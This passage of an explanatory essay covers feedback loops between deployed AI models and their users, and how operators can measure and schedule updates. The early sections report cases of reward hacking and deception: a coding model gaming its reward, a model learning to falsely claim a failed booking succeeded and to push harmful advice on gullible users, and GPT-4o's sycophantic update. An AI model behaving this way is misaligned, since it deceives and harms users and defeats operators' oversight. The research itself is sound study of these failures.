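Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more chances to cheat in live training but is less likely to get away with it. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and notice when it hasn't been done, so each attempt to cheat becomes, in effect, a bug report. The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which they state as a condition.

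Composer's clarifying questions did not meet this condition. Users could see that the model was asking questions instead of editing, but the reward did not penalize this. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring, which can also work without users. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and Cursor detected this with its monitoring tools.

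Users can also report only what they notice in time, which for Composer usually means within an hour. A crash will often appear by then, but a security hole may stay hidden for months, during which the edit looks like a success. Suppose that 100 edits include 10 with visible faults, which users undo, and 10 with hidden faults, which they keep, so users keep 90 edits in total. If training turns five of the visible faults into hidden ones, for instance by suppressing error messages, users keep 95 edits, even though 20 of the 100 are still faulty.

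Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to widen this window but bring clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening its cycle while it looked for stable training settings, and would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew longer. With a longer cycle, more faults will show up before each update, but a bad version will also stay in use for longer.

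In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested an agent in simulated customer-service conversations where customers could not see whether it had really changed their booking or order. A separate model interpreted the customers' reactions and chose examples for the agent's nightly training. This model read the reactions correctly, but in 80 per cent of the examples it chose, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

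Politeness can cause the same problem even when users know the outcome. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, a small language model attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated shop and trained each night on those that seemed successful. When it learned from the true outcomes, its average test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When a second model judged success from users' reactions, scores in three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of those three runs, one to three users had thanked the shopping model for trying and left without a purchase, and the second model had counted this as approval. The shopping model learned to stop buying, and almost all the attempts it later trained on were also failures.

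The simulated users followed fixed rules, so the decline came from the model learning from its own attempts, much like a model trained on its own text. Kongsilp then had the judging model ignore any reaction without a clear verdict. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but only between 9 and 22 after 60 days. Kongsilp links this slower decline to a shortage of usable lessons. An operator who accepts only clear feedback therefore avoids most false lessons but may have too few lessons left to maintain the model.

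### Training a model to win approval

Users may also approve of an answer that harms them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this by repeatedly training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model instead learned to talk users out of booking.

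Another setting imitated therapy. Most simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice, but a few gullible ones preferred encouragement to do something harmful, such as using drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation, and encouraged them while treating everyone else normally. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including no gullible users. In standard tests for flattery and toxicity, this model scored about the same as the original.

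These users were language models, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiment shows which behaviour such ratings reward, but not how many real people would rate that way. As in Composer's failures, the users did not change over time, so only the model drifted. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) later examined users who deliberately manipulate their feedback to plant false knowledge, which reaches everyone else through the shared weights.

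In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested training on approval from real users, using the heart reactions that people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which messages would get one, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

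| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to contain a heart. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye early. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. At the higher weight, there were about 280 more hearts and 20,800 more goodbyes per million replies.

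Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active a week later. That correlation came from chatbots that had not been trained to get hearts. Hearts may be a weaker sign of satisfaction once a chatbot gets them by ending conversations, and Han and colleagues did not report whether more people came back in the live test. The test also covered only one round of training, so it does not show how users' reactions would have changed over repeated updates.

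### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much the ratings contributed.

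OpenAI's usual tests before release had generally gone well, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured flattery. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had reacted well.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt let the company quickly alter the model's behaviour while it replaced the weights.

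This gives Cursor's argument mixed support. Users' reactions helped expose the flattery within two days of the full release, but users in the earlier test had approved of the same version. A rating shows whether someone liked an answer, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure. If users push back strongly against changes in the model, and the feedback is older than the critical delay from the section on oscillation, the loop can become unstable.

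The flattery arose in a single update, before users had had time to react to it, so the problem was again the reward, not the whole loop. A loop could have formed if OpenAI had kept the new version. If users who disliked flattery had left or stopped rating answers, the remaining ratings would have favoured flattery even more, and the next update might have increased it.

### How quickly users change

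How fast users change is harder to establish. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

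The eight-week figure is consistent with very different timescales for the users. If covert persuasion would eventually move people as far as the open conversation did, a shift of 0.034 out of 0.36 in eight weeks implies a timescale of about a year and a half. If 0.034 is the whole effect, the timescale could be a week. The effect also depends on how often the subject comes up. A flattering chatbot can flatter in any conversation, so its users might get much more exposure.

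Open persuasion by AI can be very effective. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, across 18,978 conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside studies. Velez and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a chatbot cannot force people into a persuasive conversation. How fast people change in an experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how fast they change in everyday use.

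How long a change lasts also matters, because an effect that fades overnight cannot build up over many conversations. In the experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. When the researchers instructed the AI to strengthen people's views, they found no evidence that it did. This is some evidence that a chatbot that agrees with its users will not steadily strengthen their political views, though weeks of daily flattery could have a different effect.

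Users' behavior can change while their beliefs stay largely the same. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The AI generally advised people to cut back. Its advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely as it was. Users could therefore appear to adapt quickly if an operator measures only their behavior, but slowly if it measures their beliefs.

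Reliance on chatbots seems to grow over months. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the same period. ChatGPT and its users may therefore have been changing at fairly similar speeds, unlike Composer and its programmers. Some of the shift toward personal advice may have come from new users or publicity.

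Programmers may also check a model's code less carefully as they get used to the model. Suppose that 20 per cent of edits are faulty. If programmers catch and undo 80 per cent of the faulty ones, 84 per cent of all edits survive. If they catch only 70 per cent, 86 per cent survive. That is a relative rise of about 2.4 per cent, slightly more than in Cursor's A/B test, although the model is no better. The rise would look like progress in a simple comparison over time. An A/B test avoids this error if both groups check equally carefully, but not if the new version's edits look more convincing and its users check them less.

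## Measuring how fast and how strongly an environment responds

The results of the eight-week chatbot experiment in the last section are consistent with a user timescale of either one week or a year and a half. To choose an update rate, an operator needs to know which timescale is correct and how far users will eventually move. The environment's speed b (the inverse of its timescale) and its response strength k describe these two properties.

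Even a simple retraining schedule depends on both the speed and the strength of the response. At k = −2, the best time for a full retraining is when a third of the response has arrived, as described in the section on oscillation. That takes about eight weeks if the response has a timescale of 20 weeks, but less than six days if the timescale is two weeks.

### Why prediction errors reveal neither

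Most operators already monitor their model's errors, but the section on retraining showed that responses of different strength and speed can change those errors by the same factor per round. Operators may not even be able to tell the sign of k from the errors. With full retraining in every round, the errors shrink by 30 per cent per round both for a strong opposing response of which a tenth arrives each round (k = −2, δ = 0.1) and for a mild reinforcing one of which half arrives (k = 0.4, δ = 0.5).

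If the operator now waits for users to settle before each retraining, the deviation in the first environment changes sign and doubles in size each time. In the second, it falls by 60 per cent each time.

To distinguish the two, the operator has to move the model for a reason unrelated to the data and then hold it still. If θ goes up by one unit and stays there, the environment has moved after time t by

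k(1 − e^(−bt))

The final level of the response gives k, and the pace at which it approaches that level gives b. To measure the response, the operator can train one fresh copy of the model on data from people exposed to the change and another on data from people who were not. The difference between the two copies' fitted parameters is the response so far. For a large network, comparing the copies' predictions is more meaningful than comparing their parameters.

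### What a short test captures

An A/B test that lasts a week or two ends before slow users have done much. The table assumes a timescale of 20 weeks.

| Length of test | Share of the final response |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10% |
| 4 weeks | 18% |
| 13 weeks | 48% |
| 20 weeks | 63% |
| 46 weeks | 90% |

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) notes that many companies run their experiments for only days or weeks because resources are limited and managers want quick results. Cursor's A/B test of Composer, for instance, compared how programmers reacted to two versions but didn't measure the habits they would form after months of using either.

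The response at first grows by about kb per unit of time, so a short test measures only the product of the two unknowns. A response of 0.10 after two weeks could mean k = 0.10 with a timescale of a few days, which is harmless, or k = 1.05 with a timescale of 20 weeks, which makes the loop drift.

Two readings can separate b from k if they are far enough apart. Let r be the response at time 2t divided by the response at time t. Then

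e^(−bt) = r − 1 and k = (response at t)/(2 − r)

If the timescale is 20 weeks, the reading at week 20 is 1.61 times the reading at week 10. Noise that shifts this ratio by up to 5 per cent either way can put the estimated timescale anywhere from 16 to 27 weeks. The reading at week 4 is 1.90 times the reading at week 2, and the same error in that ratio can lower the estimate to 9.5 weeks or make the response look as if it never levels off.

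Short tests can also exaggerate an effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on the msn.com homepage in which Microsoft replaced a button linking to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27 per cent. The increase on the Mail button then shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people were clicking because they were confused, and Microsoft stopped the test early.

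### Effects that pass from one user to another

Randomising individual users has a second weakness, which a longer test does not fix. A small test group can change the environment too little to show how it would respond to a full release. Suppose a navigation service finds a shortcut that saves five minutes and shows it to 1 per cent of drivers. Those drivers save nearly the full five minutes because the road stays empty. After a full release, the road fills up and the saving may vanish. The estimate of k from the test would be close to zero when the true value is strongly negative. The same problem arises with prices, because a few buyers with a new valuation tool barely affect the market.

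Shared training data cause a similar problem inside the model. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) points out that if both versions train on the pooled data, each learns from a mixture that neither would produce alone. Holtz and colleagues named the resulting error symbiosis bias, and a field experiment on a large recommender confirmed it occurs, according to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025).

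This bias makes exploration in particular look worse than it is. Suppose a new version shows more unfamiliar items, which reduces clicks by 2 per cent, but any model later trained on the data it collects gets 5 per cent more clicks. In a pooled test, both versions benefit from the data, but only the new one loses clicks by showing unfamiliar items. It therefore appears 2 per cent worse, although a full release would raise clicks by about 3 per cent.

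Training each version only on its own users' data removes this bias, but a version with 1 per cent of the users then has only 1 per cent of the data. *Tackling Interference* proposes a compromise that uses a separate model to estimate how likely each data point is to come from each version, then weights the training data by those probabilities. Neither remedy helps with crowded roads or market prices, for which the operator has to randomise whole cities or markets.

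### How Google measured what its users had learned

People learn to look at advertisements or ignore them depending on how useful the ones they have seen were. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning among its search users. A long A/B test was not enough because changing the advertisements also has an immediate effect on clicks, and small seasonal changes in that effect can be larger than the effect of learning.

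Their first solution was to add a period after the test in which both groups saw the same advertisements. Any difference in clicks during this period had to come from what the groups had seen before. They also ran an identical period before the test to check that the groups had started out alike. But a test could last several months, and the result came only after it had ended.

The second solution gave results during the test. One group saw the new version every day. Each day, Google also showed it to a new comparison group, drawn from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the old version. The two groups saw the same advertisements that day and differed only in their past exposure. The design is called "cookie-cookie-day" because Google identified people by browser cookies.

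Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level along an exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. They plot the curves but do not state the rate. The timescale is probably between a few weeks and a few months, because most of the studies lasted about three months. That would have been needlessly long if the timescale were a few days, and would have captured only 22 per cent of the response if it were a year.

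A common rate b saves time because it is already known, so one early reading is enough to estimate the final effect. If the timescale is 20 weeks, a response of 0.20 after four weeks implies an eventual response of 1.1. Google also built models that predict the final effect from the quality of the advertisements. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured quality by how relevant an advertisement was and how good the page it linked to was.

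The findings led Google to revise its advertising auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. They also led it to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say had a positive effect on the business. A short test could easily have favoured showing more advertisements. If extra advertisements raise revenue by 6 per cent at once, but users later click 8 per cent less, revenue ends up 2.5 per cent lower.

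The study covers one half of a loop, the effect of advertisements on users, and leaves out advertisers, who may also react. The common rate may not extend to other kinds of change, since Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the page design much harder to model. LinkedIn faces a similar conflict between advertising revenue and engagement. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to track how members' behaviour changes over time when they see different advertisements.

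In personalised services, the recommender also learns from the group with long exposure, so that group sees different items from the comparison group even under the same version. Freezing the stored histories of some people in the long-exposure group as they were before the test separates what people learned from what the recommender learned, but those people get worse recommendations while their histories are frozen.

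### Holdout groups, staggered releases and small probes

A holdout group keeps the old version for months or years. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps one such group out of all its experiments to measure their cumulative effect. People in a holdout group miss improvements. If the group misses every change, the operator cannot tell which one caused a difference, so estimating k requires a group that differs from other users only in the model it gets.

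Holdouts tend to make the response look too weak, because held-out users still face the same prices as everyone else and talk to friends who are not held out. If a third of the effect reaches them this way, a true k of −2 is measured as about −1.3. Groups defined by cookies also shrink as people clear them. If 5 per cent of people do so each week, only 36 per cent of the original group remains after 20 weeks, and those who remain may not be typical.

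In a staggered release, groups receive the new model one after another. On any later date they have had it for different lengths of time, so the operator can trace the whole response curve without seasonal differences between groups. Each group is small, however, which makes the estimates less precise. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day test with a true speed of one third per day. With 14 staggered groups, the estimated speed had a standard error of 2.1, over six times the true value. The estimated size of the effect was far more reliable, with a standard error of about 10 per cent.

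Sadeghi and colleagues recommend a simpler method, difference-in-differences. It uses an ordinary A/B test and subtracts the gap between the two groups in the first period from the gap in a later one. In the same simulation, this cut the standard error of the speed to 0.05. Unlike the staggered design, it counts any seasonal change in the effect as learning, which biases the estimate, but they consider large biases of this kind rare.

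Staggering by region instead of by user captures crowding and local prices, provided that each region's model trains on its own data. But the number of regions limits precision, however many people live in them. Suppose outcomes in ten regions vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of about 3 per cent. Comparing five regions with the other five gives a standard error of 1.9 per cent, so effects below about 4 per cent are hard to detect. Neighbouring regions also affect each other across their borders.

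The operator can also make small random changes to the model and measure how the data respond, as in the search for the performative optimum that Lee and Zrnic analyse. Each change has to last long enough for the environment to respond. If the environment's timescale is 20 weeks, switching θ up and down every two weeks moves s by only 5 per cent of the full response, while switching every 40 weeks moves it by 76 per cent.

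For squared error, halving the size of a probe cuts the extra loss per user to a quarter but takes four times as many users for the same precision, so the total extra loss stays the same. Smaller probes protect each person from a badly wrong model, but they measure k only near the current setting and would miss a fold like the one in the section on drift.

### Separating the model's effect from outside change

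If some people never receive the updated model, the operator can subtract their change from everyone else's. Suppose a music service raises the weight its recommender gives to jazz by one unit for a random group and holds it there. The service then measures how far the best-fitting weight has moved in each group.

| Week | Group with more jazz | Group without the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
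| 10 | −0.29 | +0.50 | −0.79 |
| 20 | −0.56 | +0.70 | −1.26 |

Jazz was becoming more popular anyway, which hid more than half of the listeners' boredom with it. Applying the formulas for two readings to the differences gives a k of about −2 and a timescale of about 20 weeks. The subtraction assumes that the outside trend affected both groups equally and that the change did not affect the second group indirectly.

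Sometimes everyone is exposed to the model, as when a whole market reads a published price forecast. The operator can then change the model on randomly chosen dates, so that the changes do not coincide with holidays or trends, and vary the size of the changes. If the environment moves twice as far after changes that are twice as large, the model is probably the cause. Returning to the old version is a weaker test, because the environment may not move back. X's algorithm apparently shifted users' opinions, but those opinions did not move back when users turned it off.

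These methods need many repetitions. Suppose outside events move s by about 5 units from month to month and a change in the model moves it by 1 unit. If the operator sets the model high or low at random each month, and the environment responds within the month, the operator needs about 400 months to reduce the standard error to half the effect. No practical experiment can measure k in such an environment, so the operator has to choose a schedule that is safe for a wide range of values.

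### From estimates to an update schedule

The music service now has estimates of −2 for k and 20 weeks for the timescale. Suppose that, within the margins of error, k could be anywhere from −1.5 to −3 and the timescale anywhere from 15 to 27 weeks. The table shows how each full retraining changes a deviation from the resting point.

| Interval between retrainings | Factor at k = −2, 20 weeks | Factor at k = −3, 15 weeks |
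|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 8 weeks | 0.01 | −0.65 |
| 13 weeks | −0.43 | −1.32 |
| 26 weeks | −1.18 | −2.29 |

Retraining every eight weeks is ideal if the estimates are exact, but every four weeks is the better choice. It avoids overshooting across the whole range of estimates and leaves at most 66 per cent of a deviation after each retraining. Shorter intervals would also be stable, so the lower limit depends on the cost of a release and the noise in a small batch of data.

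If licensing or staffing allowed only two releases a year, the service would have to take smaller steps, such as moving a third of the way to the new best fit each time. At the estimated values, this would make the loop stable. It would still overshoot, but each swing would be less than half the size of the last.

It would take a lot of exploration to stabilise this loop. If listeners respond in proportion to how often they hear the model's own choices, more than half of all recommendations would have to be random to bring k above −1. A reinforcing response could need much less exploration. With k = 1.05, for example, no interval or step size prevents drift, but making 15 per cent of recommendations random would lower k to 0.89.

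Rolling back a release restores the old model within hours, but listeners' behaviour takes much longer to recover. Four weeks with one unit too much jazz moves their behaviour by −0.36, and half of that shift remains 14 weeks after the rollback. Until the shift fades, the service should give more weight to data from the group without the change. The service also needs an early trigger for rollbacks. Two weeks after a one-unit change, the expected response is −0.19, and the strongest case in the table gives −0.37. A response more negative than −0.37 means the environment is outside the range for which the service chose its schedule.

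For opposing responses, such an early reading is almost enough to set a safe interval. If s initially moves by −0.1 per week for each unit of θ, dividing 2 by 0.1 gives 20 weeks. The exact limit for full retraining is never shorter than this, and here it is 22 weeks. This shortcut doesn't work for reinforcing responses, because one cannot tell from the early pace whether k will end above or below 1.

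### When k and b do not stay constant

One objection is that people don't respond with a fixed speed and strength, as a simple physical system might. They get used to a service, talk about it and change for reasons of their own. Sadeghi and colleagues note that a product's later features can alter the effect of an earlier one. The same person can also respond at several speeds, as described in the section on recommenders.

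Suppose listeners get bored with jazz within weeks (a response of −0.5 with a timescale of two weeks) but slowly acquire a taste for it (+1.6 with a timescale of 50 weeks). The operator would see an opposing total response of −0.25 after two weeks, almost none after 20 weeks and a moderate reinforcing response of 0.53 after a year. The final value is 1.1, so the loop would drift. The formulas for two readings would give a wrong answer at every stage, because they apply only to a response with a single speed.

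A third reading can expose this error. If the response at week 40 is far from the value that the first two readings predict, a single k and b do not describe the environment. The Google curves suggest that a single speed can fairly describe one kind of change in one population, but an operator has to check this for each service.

Some measurements stay useful even if both constants change. The early pace of the response limits how long an operator can safely wait between full retrainings, and a two-week test after each release can update the estimate of that pace. If the estimate goes from −0.19 to −0.30 over a year, the longest safe interval shrinks by about a third, whether listeners now respond more strongly or just faster. Detecting slow drift requires keeping a group on an old model for years. If the gap between that group and everyone else keeps widening at the same pace or faster,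 that is a warning sign of drift, even if k is unknown.
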